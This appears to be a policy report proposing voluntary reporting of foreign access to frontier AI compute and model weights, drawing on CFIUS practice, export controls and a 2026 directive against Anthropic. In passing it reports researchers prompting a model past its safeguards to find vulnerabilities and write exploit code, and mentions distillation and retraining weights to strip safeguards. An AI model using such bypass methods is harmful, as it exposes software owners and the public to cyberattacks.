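# Voluntary reporting of foreign access to frontier AI developers' compute and model weights

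## What developers would report, and why governments want to know

Under a proposed system of voluntary reporting, companies that build the most capable AI models would tell their government when a foreign party gains the ability to use, hold, copy or control their chips, computing power or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In return, the government would promise not to penalize a company over an arrangement, or reopen it, if the company disclosed it properly and the government cleared it. The idea comes from investment screening, in which governments review foreign investments for national security risks, and above all from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). No government appears to run a system specifically for this purpose.

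### A model in a data centre abroad

Suppose a US developer rents capacity in a data centre in a friendly country and copies its newest model onto the servers there, so that customers in the region get faster answers. An American cloud company owns 60% of the firm that operates the data centre, and a local state investment fund owns the other 40%. Local engineers maintain the machines. US policy encourages deals like this. The Trump administration has created two programmes, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica, to export American AI and secure it. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* recommends expanding them with new security guarantees.

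The US government's knowledge of the arrangement depends on which filings the arrangement triggers. If the chips needed an export licence for that country, the seller's application named the destination and the buyer, but it need not identify whose model runs on the chips a year after shipment. CFIUS would normally receive no filing, because the fund invested in a foreign firm rather than a US business.

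Other rules address related matters but do not cover this case. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until 7 December 2026, would require Americans to notify the Treasury of certain transactions with foreign persons working on listed technologies. It might cover the cloud company's stake, depending on who the foreign partner is, but a developer that only rents capacity has made no investment to report. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes two more sets of rules. Justice Department rules restrict access by "countries of concern" to bulk personal data and government-related data, which protects the customers' records but not the model. The Commerce Department indicated that it was developing supply-chain rules specific to data centres,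 but has issued no draft. The law firm concludes that the United States has no single comprehensive framework for data centres.

Officials would not routinely learn from any of these filings that a foreign fund's employees can access machines holding a copy of the newest weights. They may still hear of it from the developer, the press or intelligence. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies and the government is "playing catch-up", even though AI companies have already made voluntary commitments to share information with it.

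### Chips, compute and weights

The company in the example is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only roughly five in the United States. Ball (2025), in an essay co-written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues for regulating large developers instead of individual models. This approach is practical for foreign access because a lease, a shareholder or an engineer with a password is usually connected to several models at once, and the company holds the contracts.

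Chips are physical objects, each with an owner and a location, so an inspector can count them. Companies such as Nvidia design them, contract manufacturers make them, mostly in Taiwan, and operators install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. A foreign party that holds advanced chips can train or run any model it likes on them, including its own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* cites reporting that China trained Kimi K3, one of its leading models, on Nvidia Blackwell chips that US rules restrict.

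Compute is the work that chips do, and customers can rent it by the hour without touching a machine. A foreign party can have access to a developer's compute as a customer or as a landlord. A foreign customer may rent the developer's capacity and train a rival model on it. Or, as in the example, the developer may rent from a foreign landlord, who gains no computing power from the deal but gains some control over the power supply, the network and the servers. A form that asked only about customers would miss this second kind of access. Congress hears mostly about customers. For example, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), a letter about the annual defence bill, lists remote cloud access beside chip smuggling among the ways China is catching up.

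A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a computer repeatedly adjusts during training to improve the model's predictions. The developer stores them in a file and loads copies onto the chips that serve customers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, as much computing as generating 60 trillion tokens with the finished model. Anyone who obtains the file avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. At two bytes per parameter, the file takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes under half an hour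 to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Governments have no way to recall a copied file that is comparable to recalling a chip, which they can do at least in principle.

Another route, called distillation, needs neither chips nor weights. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts, query an American model in bulk, and train their own models on the answers. A report about data centres and shareholders would do little to expose this, since the fraudulent customer looks like any other.

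Governments want to know about lawful deals as well as thefts because officials who watch only for thefts could miss technology that foreign states acquire lawfully. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described hacking as one of many tools the Chinese Communist Party uses to acquire American technology. His other examples include buying compiled data from vendors and using a strong position in markets such as commercial drones to collect more data.

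### The legal tools already in use

Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign parties without the government's permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on commercial technology. Morgan Lewis explains that these cover advanced chips, high-performance servers and certain technologies for training models. Other rules depend on the end use or end user and on what the exporter knows, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is wrong. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, even if that person works for the developer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that an employee using an unreleased model could draw controlled information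 out of it on demand. It recommends that developers log the inputs and outputs of such models, partly to have records for any voluntary disclosure to the government.

A licence is permission to make a transfer. The exporter applies beforehand, describing the item, the recipient and the use, and any approval may come with conditions. Until June 2026, the United States had applied licensing to the chips that train AI but not to a model. On 12 June, BIS directed the developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in Lawfare. The stated worry was a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the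 models from everyone.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. He also doubts the order's legal basis. When a foreigner types a question to a model on American servers, the software doesn't move, and it is unsettled whether the answer counts as an export. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. According to Rasser's account in War on the Rocks, its arguments include the emergency-powers statute's exemption for informational materials and the doctrine that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of major economic importance.

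The episode is the best evidence so far for keeping better records. A government that knew which foreign parties held which kinds of access could have issued a narrower order, though it might not have done so. A register of data-centre partners also would not have revealed any user's nationality.

Investment screening starts with a purchase rather than a shipment. Paisant's *CFIUS After "America First Investment Policy"* describes CFIUS as an interagency body that reviews, conditions or prohibits certain foreign investments in US businesses. Heifetz and Grotto's *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy* (2025) describes the investment policy that President Trump unveiled in early 2025 as an effort to make the United States more appealing to foreign investors, so the committee screens money that the government otherwise wants to attract. Writers on AI are interested in CFIUS because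 many of its filings are voluntary and clearance is valuable to the parties. But its jurisdiction depends on a foreign person investing in a US business. Leases, cloud contracts and maintenance agreements are not investments, even though they can give a foreign party closer contact with the weights than a 5% shareholding would.

### The proposal in four steps

Applied to chips, compute and weights, the CFIUS pattern would work like this:

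1. The developer declares the foreign access. In the example, it would file a short description of the data centre, its owners, the staff who can reach the machines and the model stored there.
2. The government reviews the arrangement and decides, within a set time, whether it creates a security risk worth acting on.
3. The government may attach conditions to its approval. It might ask that only the developer's own staff hold the keys that unlock the weights, or that an older model run at that site.
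4. The developer receives a safe harbour. So long as the filing was accurate and the developer keeps to the conditions, the government will not later reopen or punish the arrangement, apart from exceptions stated in advance.

Each step has a relative in existing US law, but no law joins the four together for this purpose.

| Step | Nearest thing in force | Status for foreign access to compute and weights |
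|---|---|---|
| Declaration | CFIUS filings on investments; voluntary disclosure to BIS of possible export violations | Proposed only |
| Review | CFIUS review; BIS decisions on licence applications | Proposed only, unless the arrangement already needs a licence or involves a covered investment |
| Conditions | CFIUS mitigation measures; conditions on export licences | As for review |
| Safe harbour | CFIUS clearance of a deal the parties filed | Proposed only |

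Congress could change what the second and third rows describe without creating a voluntary scheme. According to Morgan Lewis, a pending bill would widen regulators' authority over remote access to controlled technology. Renting chips to a foreign customer might then need a licence even if the chips never move.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials of the first Trump administration, is the advocate most closely associated with the CFIUS comparison. Its website carries the opening of The Wall Street Journal's *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*. That opening supports the president's light approach to regulation, warns that advanced models already conduct cyberattacks, and asserts that Beijing's engineers are working to steal American capabilities. It argues for action but does not mention declarations, safe harbours or foreign-access reports. In September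 2026 the institute published a statement, listed on its *AI and Emerging Technology* page, that favours handling national-security risks through existing authorities. That position fits an expanded role for CFIUS or BIS better than a new statute.

Other writers support parts of the scheme. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with proportionate emergency remedies. This resembles steps two and three, although his agency would examine the security of the models themselves. Just Security's logging proposal would produce some of the evidence a declaration needs. The four-step version is therefore better read as a composite built on CFIUS than as one organisation's bill.

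### Who has access, and what the model can do

Most of the voluntary AI arrangements that the US government made in 2026 cover model testing rather than foreign access. A tester receives a model, tries to make it do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack, and records how far it gets. A reviewer of foreign access doesn't need to run the model, but does need ownership charts, leases, staff lists and access logs. A model's test results don't show whether foreigners can get access to it, since a foreign landlord may be able to copy even a model that passes every test.

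The executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns testing. It gives the government up to 30 days with certain models before release and rejects mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Frontier developers also already arrange testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* presents these evaluations as a foundation for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's plan, identifies a mandatory pre-release evaluation as its centrepiece and notes that the evaluator could not block a release.

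The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September is about company governance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". An auditor might well examine who can access the weights, but a finding in a company's internal audit falls short of a declaration to the government.

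Officials do not always keep the two subjects apart. The June order against Anthropic was based on a finding about what a model could be made to do, but it restricted who could use the model. The voluntary framework that followed the executive order may mix the two again. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes it as voluntary in name only. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including whether it bars developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

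## What counts as foreign access

A developer can report foreign access only if it can tell which parties are foreign and which ways of using, holding, copying or controlling its technology count as access. US law has several tests of who is foreign, and the same company can be foreign under one but not another. US law also has no agreed list of what counts as access. Both problems arose within hours when the US government tried to bar all foreigners from accessing two AI models in June 2026.

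### Who is foreign

Export rules have the simplest test. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a person is foreign under these rules if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and a company is foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer on a US work visa therefore counts as foreign until she gets a green card.

A company's place of incorporation is easy to check, but a test based on it is easy to get around. A Chinese firm's Delaware subsidiary, for example, would count as a US company. Regulators have therefore added ownership tests. Since 2023, US chip controls have depended partly on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and CFIUS considers who controls an investor.

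These tests can conflict. In the example of the data centre abroad, the operating firm is foreign by incorporation if its owners registered it locally, but American by majority ownership because a US cloud company holds 60%. An arm of a foreign state holds the other 40%. It may be investing only for a return, as a private fund would, but its government can give it other instructions.

A reviewer would learn more from separate answers than from a single yes-or-no answer about whether a person or company is foreign. People would give their nationality and residence, and companies would give their place of incorporation, ultimate owner and any government stake. These answers would distinguish a Canadian pension fund from a Chinese state laboratory, which are both foreign under the export definition.

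### What the party can do

Ordinary use gives a customer the least power. The customer types a question into a web page, or their software sends it through an API (a channel for connecting programs), and the developer's machines return an answer without releasing the weights. Fine-tuning gives the customer more power, because it changes how the model behaves by training a finished model a little more on new examples. Developers often sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples but never receives the weights.

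The other powers involve possession or authority, and they mean different things for chips, compute and weights.

| Power | Chips | Compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Run any software on the machines | Rent time on machines that someone else holds | Send prompts and receive answers |
| Fine-tune or reconfigure | Change the software that manages the chips | Choose which jobs run | Retrain the model on new examples |
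| Hold | Possess the hardware | Reserve capacity under a long contract | Keep the file, readable or encrypted |
| Copy | Not possible without a chip factory | Not possible: an hour used is gone | Duplicate the file at almost no cost |
| Control the site or company | Admit people to the building, cut the power, move the machines | Decide which customers get capacity | Choose who holds the passwords, or order a release |

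Someone who holds the weights can run the model, retrain it, and study it to build a competitor, as Just Security points out. A user with access only to the interface cannot do any of this directly, though a clever user may still extract sensitive information.

Foreign access depends on what a party is able to do, which is a different test from the one in export law. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone. Even a brief look at an item does not necessarily count. A foreign administrator who has the password to the weights but has never opened them has therefore not received an export. A reporting scheme would have to cover the administrator at this stage, because a government can do little if it learns of the access only after the weights have been taken.

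Defining foreign access by ability alone would be too broad, because anyone with an internet connection can use a public model. A practical threshold would exclude ordinary use and start at the power to remove safeguards by fine-tuning, hold or copy the weights, direct large amounts of compute, or manage the site.

### Hard cases under existing rules

The deemed-export rule covers cases such as a Canadian engineer who works for a developer in California on a visa and can open the weights of its newest model. It treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself.

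But an export needs a licence only if the rules control that technology for that destination or use. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the control list. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the current policy is not to enforce it. The developer would therefore ordinarily need no licence for the Canadian engineer and have no reason to tell the government.

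There are many such engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs as high as 70%, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' engineers. That doesn't quite follow, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, a scheme that required a separate filing for each of the rest would create a lot of paperwork about people the developer has already hired and checked.

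If the developer copies the weights to its own server in Japan, it has still exported them. Again, it would ordinarily need no licence for the file, though exporting the chips in the server may have required one. It is less clear whether this counts as foreign access. If only the developer's American staff can log in, no foreign company or employee has any of the powers in the table, but the Japanese government has some power over the site because its courts and police have authority there. Counting host governments would make every foreign site reportable. That seems tolerable, because a developer has far fewer sites than customers and a reviewer would want to know where they are.

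Encryption makes it harder to say whether a foreign company possesses the weights stored in its data centre. Section 734.18 of the export regulations excludes such storage from the definition of an export only if the data stays encrypted from end to end to a recognised standard, the storage company has no means to decrypt it, and the owner does not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who knowingly gives a foreign party the key needs the same permission as for the data itself.

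The exclusion suits a backup copy but is less suitable for a model in use, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights to process customers' requests, and the landlord's technicians have physical access to the chips. Two sites with the same foreign owner and the same encrypted file may therefore pose quite different risks, depending on whether the developer runs the model there and who holds the keys.

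A foreign investor with a board observer, who attends directors' meetings without voting, may have no access to chips or weights. Export rules apply only if the observer receives controlled technology, such as in a technical briefing. CFIUS can examine some small investments because they include an observer seat. The observer cannot order anyone to release a model, but may learn where it runs and which foreign deals are planned, so the seat belongs in a report as a source of information and influence.

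Once a developer publishes its weights, foreign access to them no longer counts, because Section 734.7 excludes widely disseminated software from the export regulations and no developer could list everyone who has downloaded a public file. Access before publication can still matter, since a foreign partner that receives the weights a month early has a month's start on everyone else. Publication also does not show who can access the chips on which the next version is training.

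### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic defined foreign access about as broadly as possible, covering every foreign national and every kind of access. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to the government's discovery of the researchers' report.

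Rozenshtein relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also said that an attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release had failed. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

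In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of two of the company's models, including deemed exports, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

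As Anthropic described the order, it covered a Canadian on a visa in Ohio but not an American on holiday in Toronto. An online account typically comes with a payment card and a network address, which suggest a user's location but not their nationality. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had, as it later said, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it suspended both models for all users.

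More time would have helped only somewhat. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If a nationality check gave the wrong result for one user in a thousand, a service with 200 million users would misclassify 200,000 of them. HSF Kramer noted that during the suspension Anthropic changed its privacy policy to state that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. The company might therefore be better prepared for a later order of this kind, but its users would give up some privacy.

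Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results hold, the directive withheld little from foreigners that they could not get from a Chinese developer. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, but outsiders with access to the models could repeat the comparison.

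Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown adds that Anthropic's own foreign employees received the same exemption, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. A developer can apply a rule like this far more easily than the original order, because it knows which organisations it has contracts with and each organisation knows whom it employs.

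On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings of misuse. This bargain is relevant to how voluntary such cooperation is.

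The filter applies to Americans and foreigners alike, which is consistent with the argument in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government wanted to stop deployment to everyone, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. The official's account of the failed request for a pause also supports this reading. If this reading is right, the government expected the failure to sort users by nationality, and the episode is weak evidence about how a narrower definition of foreign access would work with proper notice. It is still good evidence that nationality is the wrong thing to ask about the users of a public service.

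The directive also gave foreign labs a selling point. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese lab Z.ai responded to US policy by releasing GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access to a model that customers can download, and that a Japanese lab responded by advertising its own model as free of export-control risk. Z.ai must have had its model ready before the directive, so the directive can explain the marketing and perhaps the timing of the release, but hardly the development of the model.

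### Whether a prompt exports anything

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular customers from buying chips and chip-making equipment. Commerce had never used one against every foreign national.

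The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and section 744.22 of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber capabilities give the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a rule covering every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

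Both powers apply to exports, so the government can use them for remote access only if that access counts as an export. Sending the weights to a foreign company would easily count. But a person in Toronto who prompts a model in Virginia receives neither the weights nor the source code. Under three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry has widely relied on these opinions and that they remain on the BIS website.

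The government could reply that AI models differ from ordinary software because their answers might amount to a release of the technology if a rival can train its own model on enough of them, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing those answers to object code, the form of a program that machines run. An expert can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source code that programmers write, yet the deemed-export rule expressly leaves object code out. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chat a release.

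The analogy is good but imperfect. Distillation works at scale, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do it. A rule could reasonably treat ten million systematic queries differently from one question about a contract, but Lutnick's letter made no such distinction.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some of a model's answers as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Working instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify, for example. Users clearly receive the model's answers, so this avoids the difficulty about release. But only the dangerous answers would count. To justify banning all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not hold those answers back, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models as the controlled items and did not identify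 any controlled product that their answers would help make.

Other US laws do let the government restrict remote services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether Commerce can use the same approach, because the sanctions rest on a different statute with its own limits, including an exemption for informational materials.

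The directive treated ordinary prompting the same as access by foreign employees who handle the weights. Under the rules as they stood in June, the critics have the stronger argument about prompting, but the government has the stronger argument about those employees.

Legion LegalTech's June lawsuit over losing access to Fable 5 could have let a court settle what counts as foreign access. Legion is a US company that builds software for lawyers, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It would count as domestic under a rule based only on incorporation, but its Canadian developers' access would count as foreign under a rule based only on users. Legion argued in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's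 *'Way out of line'*. It asked the judge to strike the directive down.

The judge never ruled on the question. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). No judgment therefore prevents Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer, which could cite only the old BIS opinions and the commentators in its defense.

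### Rented chips and the Remote Access Security Act

The same uncertainty affects a foreign company that rents advanced US chips over the internet. US rules may forbid selling the chips to a Chinese company, but under the BIS opinions, a cloud provider that rents the company time on them supplies a service and exports nothing. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider may need a licence if it knows that the customer will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that knows only that the customer is training a large model is much less likely to need one.

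The *Remote Access Security Act* would close most of this gap by extending the 2018 export-control statute to remote access. A congressional summary on Congress Docket's page for the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House passed its bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's page on the act. The House bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

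That definition is not limited to chips. If BIS also placed a model on the control list, a prompt from abroad could count as remote access to a controlled item, and the government would no longer need to argue that a prompt is an export. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer from the bill that BIS lacks this power now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators also write bills to remove doubt. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the existing statute does not "explicitly" address remote access.

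A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, is closer in form to voluntary reporting. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June to let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports would concern customers the provider suspects, whereas a foreign-access declaration would describe an arrangement the developer considers legitimate. Both bills mainly cover foreign customers using American machines, so a foreign landlord's access to a developer's weights would probably go unreported under either.

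## How investment screening works and what its record shows

CFIUS has existed for just over fifty years, and most filings to it are still voluntary. Its record is therefore the best available evidence of how companies and officials might behave under voluntary reporting of foreign access. To follow one filing through the process, suppose that the state fund that part-owns the data centre in the earlier example now also wants to buy 8% of the American developer and get an observer seat on the developer's board.

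### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS could not review the lease on the data centre, but it might be able to review a stake in the developer, because the developer is a US business. Until 2018, the committee could review only investments that gave a foreign person control of a US business. Kilcrease told a congressional commission in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) that a 2018 law extended its powers. CFIUS can now also review some purchases of land near sensitive sites, and smaller investments that give the investor an active role in a business dealing with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It still cannot review purely passive investments.

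The observer seat would give the fund an active role, so review would depend on whether the developer is one of these sensitive businesses. CFIUS has no technology list of its own and uses export controls to define critical technology. Kilcrease warned that a Chinese venture investment in a promising American AI start-up would therefore escape review if no export list covered the start-up's technology. The decision not to enforce the 2025 listing of model weights may leave that gap open for a company whose only sensitive technology is a model.

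A large developer would probably qualify for more ordinary reasons. It may hold sensitive data on millions of users, and Heifetz and Grotto complain that ordinary software can count as critical technology just because it includes common encryption supplied by another company. CFIUS might therefore review an investment in a frontier developer because of its encryption, without having a settled view of its model weights. Kilcrease proposed a separate export-list category for technologies where the government wants to screen investments but not control exports. The category would apply only to investors from the countries of greatest concern.

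### Which filings are compulsory

The 2018 law also allowed CFIUS to make some filings compulsory for the first time. The regulations require a filing when a US business makes critical technology that the foreign investor would need an export licence to receive. They also require one when an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. The fund's 8% stake is well below that threshold, so filing is voluntary unless the developer has technology that needs a licence for the fund's country.

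According to Kilcrease, the compulsory filings are meant to show officials the deals most likely to raise security concerns. She judged that voluntary filing had "generally worked well" for the rest, because investors want the safe harbour that comes with clearance. Keeping most filings voluntary also limits the committee's caseload. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within its jurisdiction, while it reviews 300 to 500. A general duty to file would multiply its caseload at least twentyfold, mostly with harmless deals.

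A company that doesn't file with CFIUS risks a later review, and the committee's power to call in a deal never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). Steptoe, another law firm, notes that CFIUS has reviewed deals years after they closed. The committee can then impose conditions or recommend that the President order the investor to sell.

### From declaration to decision

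If the fund and the developer decide to file, they jointly submit either a short declaration or a full notice. A declaration suits a simple deal with a familiar investor. Steptoe advises against one where ownership is complex, a foreign government has extensive interests, or the business holds critical technology, and the fund's investment largely fits that description.

If they try a declaration anyway, the committee has 30 days to assess it. It can then:

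- clear the investment, which brings the safe harbour;
- ask the parties for a full notice;
- tell them that it cannot decide on the basis of the declaration, leaving them free to file a notice or go ahead without protection; or
- begin a full review on its own initiative.

CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025, according to its annual report to Congress. It cleared 92, asked for a notice in 36 cases and could not decide in 11. The parties withdrew the remaining one, and the committee began no reviews of its own. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* calls the 11 undecided answers "shoulder shrug" letters. A company that receives one has told the government about its deal but still has no safe harbour.

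The parties normally submit a draft notice first, and in 2025 officials took an average of just over five working days to comment on it. The formal notice then starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, with 15 extra days in extraordinary circumstances. It must investigate deals that would give a foreign government control unless officials determine that they will not harm national security. The fund's small stake would not trigger that rule, but the committee investigated 114 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, so the parties should expect to wait longer than 45 days.

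During this time, officials consider what the investor might do and how sensitive the business is. They may decide to allow the observer seat only with conditions. According to an official CFIUS page, other laws must give the government too little authority to deal with the risk, the conditions must resolve it, and officials must be able to verify and enforce compliance. In 2025, conditions included limits on who could enter facilities or use certain systems, separate computer networks, and notice to the government before a company moved its stored data.

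If no conditions would be adequate, the committee can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and Presidents made nine such decisions. The committee's influence extends beyond those nine cases, because parties usually withdraw before a formal prohibition. In 2025, seven sets of parties abandoned their deals after officials either found no adequate conditions or proposed ones the parties would not accept.

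The parties can also use withdrawal to extend the timetable. With the committee's permission, they can withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. A case that takes the full 90 days, restarts once and takes 90 more meets every statutory deadline, even though the company has waited six months.

### The record for 2025

CFIUS handled 347 covered transactions (filings on deals within its jurisdiction) in 2025. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 325 for 2024. The table compares the two years, using the committee's report and comparisons by Steptoe and Pillsbury.

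| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Declarations cleared within the assessment period | 78% | 66% |
| Notices that went to investigation | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn during investigation | 49 | 58 |
| Share of notices with conditions | 9% | 12% (25 notices) |
| Non-notified deals examined | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries into them | 76 | 62 |
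| Filings requested as a result | 12 | 9 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Fines disclosed | 5 | None |

The committee says it cleared 67% of covered transactions in the first 30 or 45 days, but its own tables suggest a lower share of filings. It cleared 92 declarations early, and at most 90 notices ended in the first review without a withdrawal, which together make up about 52% of the 347 filings. The 67% probably counts each deal once. Leaving out the 37 notices that parties refiled during the year and the 36 declarations that officials sent back for a notice gives about 274 deals, and 182 (92 plus 90) is 66% of that. Counting by deal helps a company estimate the chance that its deal will clear early, while an agency planning its staff needs to count every filing it will have to read.

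The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 makes the two years harder to compare. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes part of the rise in withdrawals and extensions, and part of the fall in inquiries into non-notified deals, to the shutdown. By law, the committee's deadlines pause when funding lapses, and its statistics exclude those days. A notice accepted in mid-September that took 90 official days to resolve would have kept the parties waiting about 133 days. Two further lapses in early 2026 brought the total time without funding to more than 120 days, some of which affected notices filed late in 2025. An AI developer that needed an answer before opening a data centre would have the same problem if its reviewers depended on annual funding.

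China accounted for the most notices, 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when the committee counted each deal only once. Pillsbury infers that Chinese buyers are withdrawing and refiling more often. The industry tables show 17 notices for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, up from four in 2024, and six for companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. The tables have no category for AI developers, so they cannot show how often the committee has considered foreign investment in a frontier company.

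### Deals the committee never sees

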